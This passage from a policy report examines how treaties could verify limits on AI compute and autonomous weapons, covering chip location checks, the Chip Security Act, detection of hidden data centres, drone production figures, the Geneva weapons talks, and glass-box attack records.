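CSET sees the main benefits of location checks as giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. Nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also thinks supporters have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings, and recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results. Avellar likewise suggests starting with timed replies, then sending an inspector or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong.

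Some of CSET's advice would carry over to a treaty. CSET recommends that one body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent operator run the servers. Under export controls, the US Commerce Department could certify that operator, but a treaty would need an operator that both Washington and Beijing accepted.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips so that officials could check for diversion. Eight members introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 does not require timed replies, so the Commerce Department could choose another method, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site.

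Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a forum post that quotes the March text, points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. She also objects to the deadlines, some of which are longer than in the original bill:

| Requirement | Deadline in the March text | If the Act becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for every exported advanced chip | 1 year (originally 180 days) | December 2027 |
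| A rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 1 year (originally 180 days) | December 2027 |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years (originally 1 year) | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the Commerce Department wants them | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The Act was close to becoming law on 4 December 2026. In July, legislators moved to put it and two other export control bills into the annual defence bill, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text had not appeared,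 so the deadlines may have changed again.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has also begun to act on its own, announcing on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

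Nvidia's public objection to location tracking has been more about trust than engineering. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the company fears losing foreign customers who suspect a tracked chip of spying on them. The Chinese government also opposes tracking, which it now associates with American export controls, but a treaty would require China to accept it on its own territory.

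The Act would cover only exported chips. A treaty would also have to cover chips that stay in the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. The March text allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record every exported chip's location and user. Such a record could later form part of a baseline declaration.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ended up using its servers, according to a New York Times investigation described in Pao's *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (2026). A location check would have found these servers where their owners said they were. The Institute for Security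 and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting computing power remotely "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

Remote use would not undermine a production cap, because each chip counts once no matter who rents it. It would matter under a limit on holdings, because the parties would have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia with a Chinese owner and a Chinese user counts toward China's total.

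### Searching for undeclared data centres

Location checks work only on chips that someone has registered. To find the others, inspectors must search for the buildings that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties tracked every new chip, this search would be needed only at the start of a treaty, because a hidden stock could not grow. In practice, some new chips would probably go untracked, so the search would have to continue.

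Production records would give inspectors a rough idea of how many chips to look for. Public estimates leave 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of them, though that figure is a judgement rather than a count. A million chips would then be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The most useful sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and must remove the same amount of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore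 stands out in a satellite photograph.

Smaller sites look more ordinary. The last two columns of this table show how long each site could take to do a given amount of training, assuming each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate used for the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
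| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those at hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a 12-metre container | 4 months | 317 years |

Whether satellites are good enough depends on the limit the parties choose. Two of the proposals ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A site too small for satellites to find reliably would need at least three years for such a run, which leaves time to find it in other ways. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which a site of 10,000 H100s could exceed in little more than a day.

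Other kinds of search have similar weaknesses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same roofs and need permission to fly over. Electricity records can reveal a building that uses a large, constant amount of power. But smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, and the United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data centre is just one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, whereas a state can use its own satellites without permission.

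### The evidence for ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The figure is based on a single open study. A data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

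The test included only four sites below 10 megawatts. They used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test gives no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A real search would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors searching a million buildings would have a thousand false alarms to rule out.

The study shows that a 10-megawatt site can be detected, and the facts about cooling equipment suggest why smaller ones are harder to find. The study does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find, since intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers and combining several kinds of evidence should help.

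Undeclared chips are harder to find when someone deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They had no test of a concealed data centre to draw on, and they list concealment among the limitations of their work.

Newer chips will also raise the limit, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing capacity. If a new chip did three times as much computation per watt as an H100, a 10-megawatt site would hold 30,000 H100-equivalents.

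A production cap is less vulnerable to small hidden sites than a limit on training. One site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 1 per cent of an annual cap of a million. To hide chips equal to a quarter of the cap, a state would need 25 such sites, or 250 sites of 1,000. Suppose that each larger site has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, each smaller one has a 1 per cent chance, and the chances are independent. The other side would then have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25 sites (1 − 0.9²⁵) and a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250 (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), so using smaller sites would hardly help the cheater in this example. But a state that wanted a small cluster for one forbidden training run would have to hide only one site.

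### Informants and whistleblowers

People who work at a hidden site know about it even if it blends in with its surroundings. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Human sources may be most useful for finding the small sites that satellites miss, but those sites employ fewer people who could reveal them. If each worker has a 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 200 workers has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, while one with 20 has an 18 per cent chance.

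Those percentages are invented, and the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a government that treats informing as treason can frighten every worker at once. A treaty could offer informants rewards and a safe place to live abroad, but it could do less to protect relatives who stayed behind. Journalists and courts give potential informants in an open society more ways to come forward, so the same rules might expose cheating there more readily than in a closed rival state.

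Evidence from chip smuggling suggests how human sources could help inspectors. Journalists learned much of what is known about the Chinese market in smuggled chips by talking to dealers. Investigators who identify a smuggler can learn about earlier shipments, which is one reason Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades. A former employee of a secret data centre might know when its chips arrived and who supplied them, and inspectors could compare that account with the register.

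Informants can also be wrong or dishonest, especially if they are paid. The Versailles commission's rewards brought in far more denunciations than its officers could investigate. A treaty body would need staff to sort through tips and a right to inspect the sites mentioned in them. Following up a tip about an undeclared building would probably require a challenge inspection, which governments have been reluctant to request.

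## Limits on building autonomous weapons

A small attack drone can be assembled on a kitchen table, while AI chips are made in large fabs full of rare machines. Larger uncrewed weapons, such as combat aircraft and ships, still come mostly from big plants and shipyards, where inspectors could probably count them. But the factory controls that worked for missiles would not work for small drones.

### Drone output in 2026

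Most small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from the drone's camera. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gave an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026. The two figures are compatible if FPV drones make up most of the total, but the low and high ends of the FPV estimate differ by a million drones.

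Ukrainian officials claim they could build far more, over 30 million drones and robots a year, if their allies paid for them (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*).

Even published figures are easy to misread. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported that orders from Ukraine's procurement agency had grown to 5.5 times their level a year earlier, and deliveries to almost 3.7 times. Neither figure measures production, despite the headline, and growth to 3.7 times the old level is a rise of 270 per cent, not 370. A treaty would have to specify whether a drone counts when an army orders it, when a factory finishes it or when a unit receives it.

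Figures for the other large producers are older and rougher. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, gave Reuters estimates for several countries in November 2025:

| Country | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million a year | Output |
| Russia | About 4 million a year | Output |
| China | Probably more than 8 million a year | Capacity |
| United States | About 50,000 a year | Purchases by the Army alone |

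If Driscoll and Zelensky were both right about Ukraine, its drone output grew two and a half times in eight months, so the estimate for Russia may be badly out of date too. Vladimir Putin had said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. China publishes no total for military drones, but it dominates the civilian market, and its wartime capacity would depend largely on how many civilian production lines it converted. The US Army told Reuters it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years.

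A cap based on any of these figures would soon be out of date. If negotiators had capped Ukraine's output at its late 2025 level, Ukraine would have been producing a year's allowance every five months by the following summer.

### Hundreds of producers and mostly civilian parts

Ukrainian officials say the country had seven drone manufacturers before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and about 500 by 2025. The largest make tens of thousands of drones a month. Volunteer groups have also taught civilians to assemble FPV drones at home and send them to the army.

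An FPV drone has a frame, four motors with propellers, a flight controller, a camera, a radio and a battery. Hobbyists buy the same parts to build racing drones. Only the explosive charge and its fuse are clearly military, and soldiers often attach those near the front. The parts cost a few hundred dollars, and many come from China.

Reliance on Chinese parts might seem to offer inspectors a choke point. A quadcopter needs four motors, so a monitor who knew how many motors a country had bought could set an upper limit on its drones:

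> maximum number of quadcopters = (motors in stock + motors made + motors imported − motors exported) ÷ 4

A country needs 40 million motors to build 10 million drones. A 5 per cent error in counting them would be 2 million motors, enough for 500,000 drones. Legitimate uses would cause much of the error, because pilots replace broken motors and farmers buy drones to spray crops. Centrifuge rotors in Iran were a better item to count, since few workshops could make them and there was almost no other demand for them.

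Export controls have not stopped the growth either. China has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023, yet Ukraine's drone output rose from about 2 million in 2024 to the 10 million Zelensky claimed in 2026. China didn't design those controls to cap Ukrainian production, and smugglers and middlemen weakened them, so this is only a partial test of a parts limit. A country under such a limit could also make more parts itself, as Ukraine began to do. In March 2025, the manufacturer Vyriy delivered a batch of 1,000 FPV drones that it said used only Ukrainian-made components.

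### Modules that finish an attack

An ordinary FPV drone often fails in its last few hundred metres. As it descends, hills or buildings block the radio signal, or the enemy jams it, and the pilot loses control. Manufacturers now sell small add-on computers that take over at this point. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software recognises the same shape in each video frame and steers towards it, so the drone can complete the attack even if the link fails.

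Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Such guidance was still rare when she wrote. In 2024, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, or 0.5 per cent of the roughly 2 million it made.

The modules are cheap compared with most military electronics. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has advertised one that adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, or $50 to $100 for a $500 drone. Auterion, a drone software company, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit.

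Most of these modules probably do not make a drone an autonomous weapon as diplomats in Geneva use the term, because a person has chosen the target. The chair of the expert group there explained the distinction on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. A weapon falls within the group's description if personnel give it only a category of targets and it selects which objects to attack, but not if they send it against a particular formation they have identified.

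A module that can follow one tank already has a camera feed, a processor and control of the steering. To choose a tank by itself, it needs software that recognises tanks, and perhaps a faster processor. Russia seems to have taken this step. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets by itself. The drone ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that companies also put in delivery robots and factory cameras.

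### What an inspector at the gate would learn

At Votkinsk, 30 Americans monitored a single missile plant. If each of Ukraine's 500 drone producers had one site that needed as many inspectors, the treaty body would have to employ 15,000 inspectors for that country alone. Many producers have several sites, and the estimate also leaves out people who assemble drones at home.

Inspectors would need fewer posts if they watched only large producers, but a producer could then split its work between smaller workshops. Assemblers need little more than benches, soldering irons and 3D printers, so a workshop can move in a day.

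Inspectors would also struggle to count drones at the factory gate. If 500 producers make 10 million drones a year between them, each makes an average of 20,000 a year, or 55 a day. A small FPV drone fits in a 9-litre box (30 by 30 by 10 centimetres), so a day's output would take up about 500 litres, roughly the boot of a family car. Unlike at Votkinsk, inspectors would have to search every vehicle and most bags.

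With enough staff, inspectors could count the finished drones leaving a factory, weigh them, record their serial numbers, and check whether each had a radio and a separate computer. They could not tell whether a customer would use a drone to film crops or to carry explosives, and they could not count drones that left as parts to be assembled elsewhere.

Counting only autonomous drones would be harder still, because a drone can be made autonomous after it passes inspection. Suppose a state has 100,000 remotely piloted drones that already carry suitable computers. If loading new software takes five minutes per drone, 200 technicians working ten hours a day can convert 24,000 drones a day and finish in just over four days. If the drones instead lack computers, and fitting and testing a module takes half an hour per drone, the job takes 25 days.

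These numbers are invented, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, inspectors who visited each site only once in several years, as under the CFE treaty, would hardly be better off. Even monthly visits would probably miss a four-day conversion, and the other side would then need months to respond. In Nitze's inequality, breakout time would be shorter than response time alone.

A treaty could count guidance modules as well as drones. But a module fits in a pocket, and a general-purpose computer becomes one only when someone installs the guidance software. If the treaty instead counted every small armed drone, whether a person or software controls it, inspectors would not have to examine the software, but they would still have to search for the workshops that build the drones.

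### Larger weapons from fewer plants

Factory controls would work better for larger systems, because fewer companies can build them, each unit costs more, and they are harder to hide.

| Weapon | Where producers build it | What inspectors could count | Main way round the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | A few aircraft plants | Finished airframes | Removing the pilot from existing aircraft |
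| Large uncrewed ships | Shipyards | Hulls under construction | Arming an unarmed vessel later |
| Long-range attack drones | Big plants, or many dispersed sites in wartime | Airframes and engines | Undeclared assembly sites |
| Small attack drones | Hundreds of workshops, and homes | Drones at the largest plants | Small workshops, parts and software |

Among autonomous weapons, combat aircraft most resemble the missiles that past treaties have limited. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, and in 2023 it used a planning figure of 1,000. That is few enough for each aircraft to have a registered number, like the missiles and bombers under New START. A treaty could copy START's rule for bombers and count an aircraft when its airframe first leaves the assembly building.

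If the cap covered both autonomous and remotely piloted aircraft, inspectors would not have to determine whether software or a person controlled them. They would still have to watch for crewed aircraft being converted to fly without a pilot. The United States already turns retired F-16 fighters into pilotless targets, so a state could enlarge its uncrewed fleet without building new airframes. The parties would need a rule on conversions, and probably a baseline that included the crewed aircraft most suitable for conversion.

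Large uncrewed ships take longer to build than small drones and are easier to see. Sea Hunter, an experimental uncrewed ship of the US Navy, is about 40 metres long, and a hull of that size spends months in a yard where satellites can photograph it. Verification is harder after the ship leaves the yard, because navies can bolt missile launchers in shipping containers to any deck with enough space. A cap on armed ships would therefore need inspections in port, while a cap on all large uncrewed ships would restrict some that only survey the seabed. Explosive boats about five metres long pose the same problem as small drones, because a boat workshop can build them indoors.

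Long-range attack drones, a kind of loitering munition, fall in between. They fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on the target. Russia developed its Geran drones from the Iranian Shahed and makes most of them at a large complex at Alabuga in Tatarstan. It has also made long-range drones in Izhevsk. A Geran is about 3.5 metres long. Soviet inspectors at Magna had to check cargo longer than 3.25 metres if it was also wide enough, so the INF procedures could be adapted fairly easily to a plant making Gerans. Two plants would need about 60 inspectors at the Votkinsk rate.

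Ukraine shows how a war can change this. Its producers make an average of 300 long-range drones a day (about 110,000 a year) and plan to reach 1,000 a day (365,000 a year), according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Russia bombs Ukrainian arms plants, so manufacturers spread their work across secret sites. If Ukraine declared the addresses to a treaty body, it would risk giving Russia a list of targets. Russia has a similar problem, since Ukrainian drones have attacked Alabuga.

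A state building 300 long-range attack drones a day would reach an annual cap of 10,000 in 33 days, and one building 1,000 a day would reach it in ten. Inspectors would therefore have to compare records weekly, whereas parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe exchanged theirs once a year. A peacetime cap on these drones looks feasible if production lines are few and slow when the treaty starts, but it would be much harder to impose on an industry that has already learned to spread production across many sites.

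### Whether inspectors can verify a ban at all

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, judged that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). The commission also wanted the government to look for technical means of verifying future agreements, so it did not regard the problem as permanent.

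Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, agrees with much of this. He thinks armies would find inspection of their control software far too intrusive, and he shares Lamberth and Scharre's worry about later updates. He calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously.

Altmann avoids this problem by proposing a different ban, on all armed uncrewed vehicles. Inspectors could visit bases to confirm that uncrewed vehicles had no weapons or fittings for them, such as machine guns, bomb bays, or hard points (the attachment points under a wing or fuselage for bombs and missiles). Observers at military exercises could check that no armed uncrewed vehicles took part, as they could under the CFE treaty and the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

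But Altmann himself considered this option lost. Around 40 countries already had armed uncrewed aircraft when he wrote, about 30 were producing or developing their own, and he did not expect these countries to give the aircraft up soon. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons alone was politically more realistic, because armies did not yet depend on them. He warned that the chance for such a ban might be lost within a few years, and the spread of guidance modules since then suggests that this is happening.

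The visible features he relies on also work better for some weapons than others. An inspector on the ground can see the strong hard points that a Reaper-sized aircraft needs to carry missiles. An FPV drone needs none, since a soldier can fix a charge to the frame with tape or cable ties. A Geran carries its warhead inside the body, which makes it recognisable as a weapon but leaves nothing under the wings to inspect. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would therefore be verifiable for large aircraft but harder to verify for small drones, many of which would be unarmed when inspected and could be armed later.

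Altmann also suggests measures short of counting production. States could exchange photographs of their remotely controlled weapons, as the CFE treaty and the Vienna Document required for major conventional weapons, and also state the size of each type. They could accept visits to bases, preferably by an international body like the OPCW. A treaty body could collect accounts from witnesses and search the internet for signs of violations. These measures would support his main proposal to check records of each attack afterwards.

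Harack and colleagues, who proposed the verification hardware for data centres, put more weight on the political barriers to verifying mobile AI devices in weapons, which they expect to be severe. Inspecting a commercial data centre might expose a company's secrets. An inspector who examined a drone's computer could learn how to jam or deceive it, so a state at war would have good reason to refuse inspection.

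The commission, Altmann, and Harack and colleagues all doubt that inspectors could establish by examining a weapon that it will not act autonomously. Altmann is more hopeful about verification only because he would check something else, either the weapon's visible equipment or the record of its use. A cap on the production of autonomous weapons alone would require the inspection that he rules out.

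### The landmine and cluster munition model

Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons point to two treaties that have no permanent body of inspectors. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter small bombs. Both ban production as well as use, so they are closer to a production cap than most agreements on conventional arms.

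The treaties rely mainly on the parties' own reports. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a state sends its first report within 180 days of joining and updates it every year. The report lists the state's stocks, the mines it has destroyed, and its progress in closing or converting mine factories. Other parties can ask for clarification through the UN secretary-general. If the answers do not satisfy them, a majority can send up to nine experts to investigate for up to 14 days. The parties have preferred to settle doubts through discussion.

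Campaigners do much of the checking on whether governments comply with the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published its Landmine Monitor since 1999, and a sister publication covers cluster munitions. Its researchers compare governments' reports with news coverage, company catalogues and evidence from the field. Journalists and human rights groups documented mines laid in Yemen in 2011, and in 2013 Yemen admitted that this had breached the landmine treaty.

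The results are good by the treaties' own measures. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s the Monitor listed only about a dozen as producers. Parties to the cluster munition convention finished destroying their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions, in 2023.

However, nobody independently verified that every party had declared all its stocks. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Many states that did join had decided they could do without the weapons, so they had little reason to cheat. A state like Ukraine, whose defence depends on drones, would have more reason to cheat on a drone limit.

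The model also suits a ban better than a cap. Under a ban, a campaigner's photograph of a newly made mine in a party's depot is strong evidence of a violation. Under a cap of a million attack drones, a campaigner who photographed a new drone would also need its serial number and access to the register to show that it was over the limit. A state could report an output of 980,000 when it had built 1.3 million, and outsiders could not disprove the figure without much better information on production.

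Civil society groups could still help by compiling a public list of drone models with autonomous functions, much as Landmine Monitor names mine producers. Companies advertise these functions to attract customers. The list would show which types exist better than how many are made, and it would miss software that an army had written for itself.

### Production in the Geneva text

The group of governmental experts in Geneva came close to including a rule on production in its report. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, included a provision that states "shall refrain from manufacturing", acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war.

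The draft let a state build as many autonomous weapons as it liked, provided that they could be used lawfully. It limited the quantity only of forbidden weapons. States could keep some of these for training and for developing countermeasures, "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and had to destroy them afterwards. The draft gave no number and did not require states to tell anyone how many they kept.

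Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the drafters adapted the paragraph from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A participant in the January consultations objected that they had left out the convention's reporting and transparency requirements. The convention requires states that keep cluster munitions for training to report their type and quantity. Without such a requirement, other governments could not judge how many weapons a state had kept.

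The draft left compliance to each state and did not provide for declarations, inspections or a verification body. It called on governments to review the legality of new autonomous weapons, and of changes that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. They could voluntarily share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. They had to prevent violations on their territory and have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations.

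The requirement to review modifications is useful because a software update can turn a lawful weapon into an unlawful one. But the state that writes the update also reviews it and does not have to show anyone else the result.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed the production paragraph on 3 September 2026, during the group's last session. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation could accept the paragraph if a future instrument explained how it would work in practice, including the exceptions for countermeasures. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, though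 Brazil expected later talks to return to the subject. Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of diversion.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the group adopted its report by consensus the next day. When in den Bosch presented it to diplomats the following week, he summarized it as covering a description of the weapons, the application of existing law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentioned neither production limits nor verification. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

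The adopted description could still matter for a later cap. In den Bosch explained that whether a weapon fits it depends on what the weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A state could not exempt a drone by calling it remotely piloted if the drone could also choose its own targets. SALT II had a similar rule for aircraft that could do a bomber's job, but it required differences visible from outside. With a drone, an inspector would have to find out what the software could do.

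Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated on the record that nothing in it should affect states' legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require them to share source code or training data. That position would make it difficult to limit production. Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones, so its objection would carry weight in any talks on factory inspections. The review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so any participating state could keep a production rule out of that instrument too.

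## Checking human control from records and wreckage

Inspectors at a factory cannot tell whether a drone will choose its own targets, so the main alternative is to check after an attack whether a person chose the target. The evidence can come from the attacker's records or from the wreckage, which the other side usually collects. Both methods check how a state uses its weapons, so neither can verify a production cap, though they could supply some of the figures a cap would need.

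### The glass box

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to check an attacker's records under a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones if a person chose every target. The army would keep the full record of each attack, and an international body would hold only a short code computed from it.

The code is a hash, the output of a mathematical function that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Changing even one bit of a video changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different video with the same hash. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash, but the international body can use the hash to recognise the original record later without having seen it before.

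A sealed device stores the codes. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public, so every party could check what it does. If a reusable drone fires a missile at a truck, the scheme works like this:

1. Before the mission, the operator and the commander unlock the weapon with physical keys that carry codes for their identities.
2. The console records what the operator sees on the screen, a video of the operator's hands, and every command.
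3. At 14:32:07, the operator orders the drone to fire. The console's glass box stores the time and a hash of the record from the last moments before the order.
4. At 14:32:08, the drone fires. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
5. The console immediately sends its code and time stamp to the drone, where the second box stores them too.
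6. Inspectors visit periodically, check that both boxes work, and copy the codes.
7. If the international body later asks about the attack, the army hands over the record. The body computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

An order can have caused a shot only if it came first. The console's code in the drone's black box shows that the console and the drone were in contact at the time.

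Altmann later suggested that the body could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones. It would wait until the record no longer had military value, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. He also suggested that the codes could go to a national server for inspectors to download remotely. At 40 bytes for each code and time stamp, ten million attacks would need only 400 megabytes.

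Gubrud and Altmann propose letting the army reveal only selected details of an attack. The console would then have to hash the record in pieces, because a single hash can confirm only the complete file.

### What a matching record proves

A matching hash proves nobody has altered the record since the box stored the code, but the record may have been false from the start. An army could film an operator pressing a button after software had already picked the target. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. The time stamp makes forgery harder, because the army would have to fake the evidence before or during the attack, without knowing what witnesses on the ground would report.

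The clocks also have to agree. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or so a day, which is enough to make a shot fired on a human order appear to come before that order. The boxes would need to synchronise their clocks regularly, and could not rely on satellite signals where the enemy was jamming them.

Even a genuine click by an operator may involve little judgement. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy allowed semi-autonomous weapons to suggest targets as long as an operator selected them. Gubrud and Altmann objected that the directive did not explain what selecting meant. It could mean moving a cursor onto a target, or only saying "go" when a single target appeared. They wanted the treaty to require an unmistakable action to start each attack, and a separate one to select the target whenever there was any ambiguity. The commander would also need enough information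 to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

The records could help enforce such a standard. If an operator approved 40 targets in ten minutes, an investigator would see that each decision took 15 seconds on average. But the hashed record covers only the moments before the order. A quick approval might follow an hour of careful surveillance, so the investigator would need earlier records to interpret it.

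### Single-use drones, jamming and missing records

A small attack drone destroys itself and any glass box on board when it hits its target. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This avoids putting a glass box on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. But both hashes would then come from equipment in the same place, so investigators would lose the independent evidence from the weapon.

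Jamming can also leave gaps in the records. If a drone has a guidance module, the console can record which target the pilot marked. But if the link then fails, the station receives no data from the end of the flight, when the software may have lost the marked vehicle and followed another. An honest army whose links were jammed would therefore have incomplete records, much like those of an army that was cheating.

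Random checks also cover only attacks that the army has recorded. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and inspectors could then ask what had happened to each one. But in a war, many drones crash or lose contact before they attack. If an army used 10,000 drones and recorded 3,000 attacks, it could say that the other 7,000 had been lost, and inspectors could not easily tell whether 500 of them had made autonomous attacks. An unregistered drone would not appear in the records.

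Altmann lists some signs that could prompt an investigation, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. He thinks the technology would be cheap, since armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks. But he acknowledges researchers still need to study how states might cheat, work out the rules for self-destroying weapons, and test the boxes. He suggests states could start before a treaty exists by giving hashes of their recordings to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic.

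### What investigators can learn from a wreck

Wreckage can provide evidence without the attacker's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that controls on autonomous weapons should rely mainly on evidence from the weapons' use. Inspectors can look for the special materials and equipment that nuclear and chemical weapons need, but a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

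Investigators would first check whether a recovered drone could receive commands. Kallenborn considers the lack of a remote link strong evidence of autonomous operation. He also thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone lacked autonomous capabilities, though the presence of one would prove little. The two checks are more useful together:

| Remote link | AI chip | What the wreck suggests |
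|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A person probably controlled the drone |
| Yes | Yes | A person or software may have chosen the target |
| No | No | The drone probably flew to fixed coordinates or homed in on a signal |
| No | Yes | Software may have chosen the target, or only found the way there |

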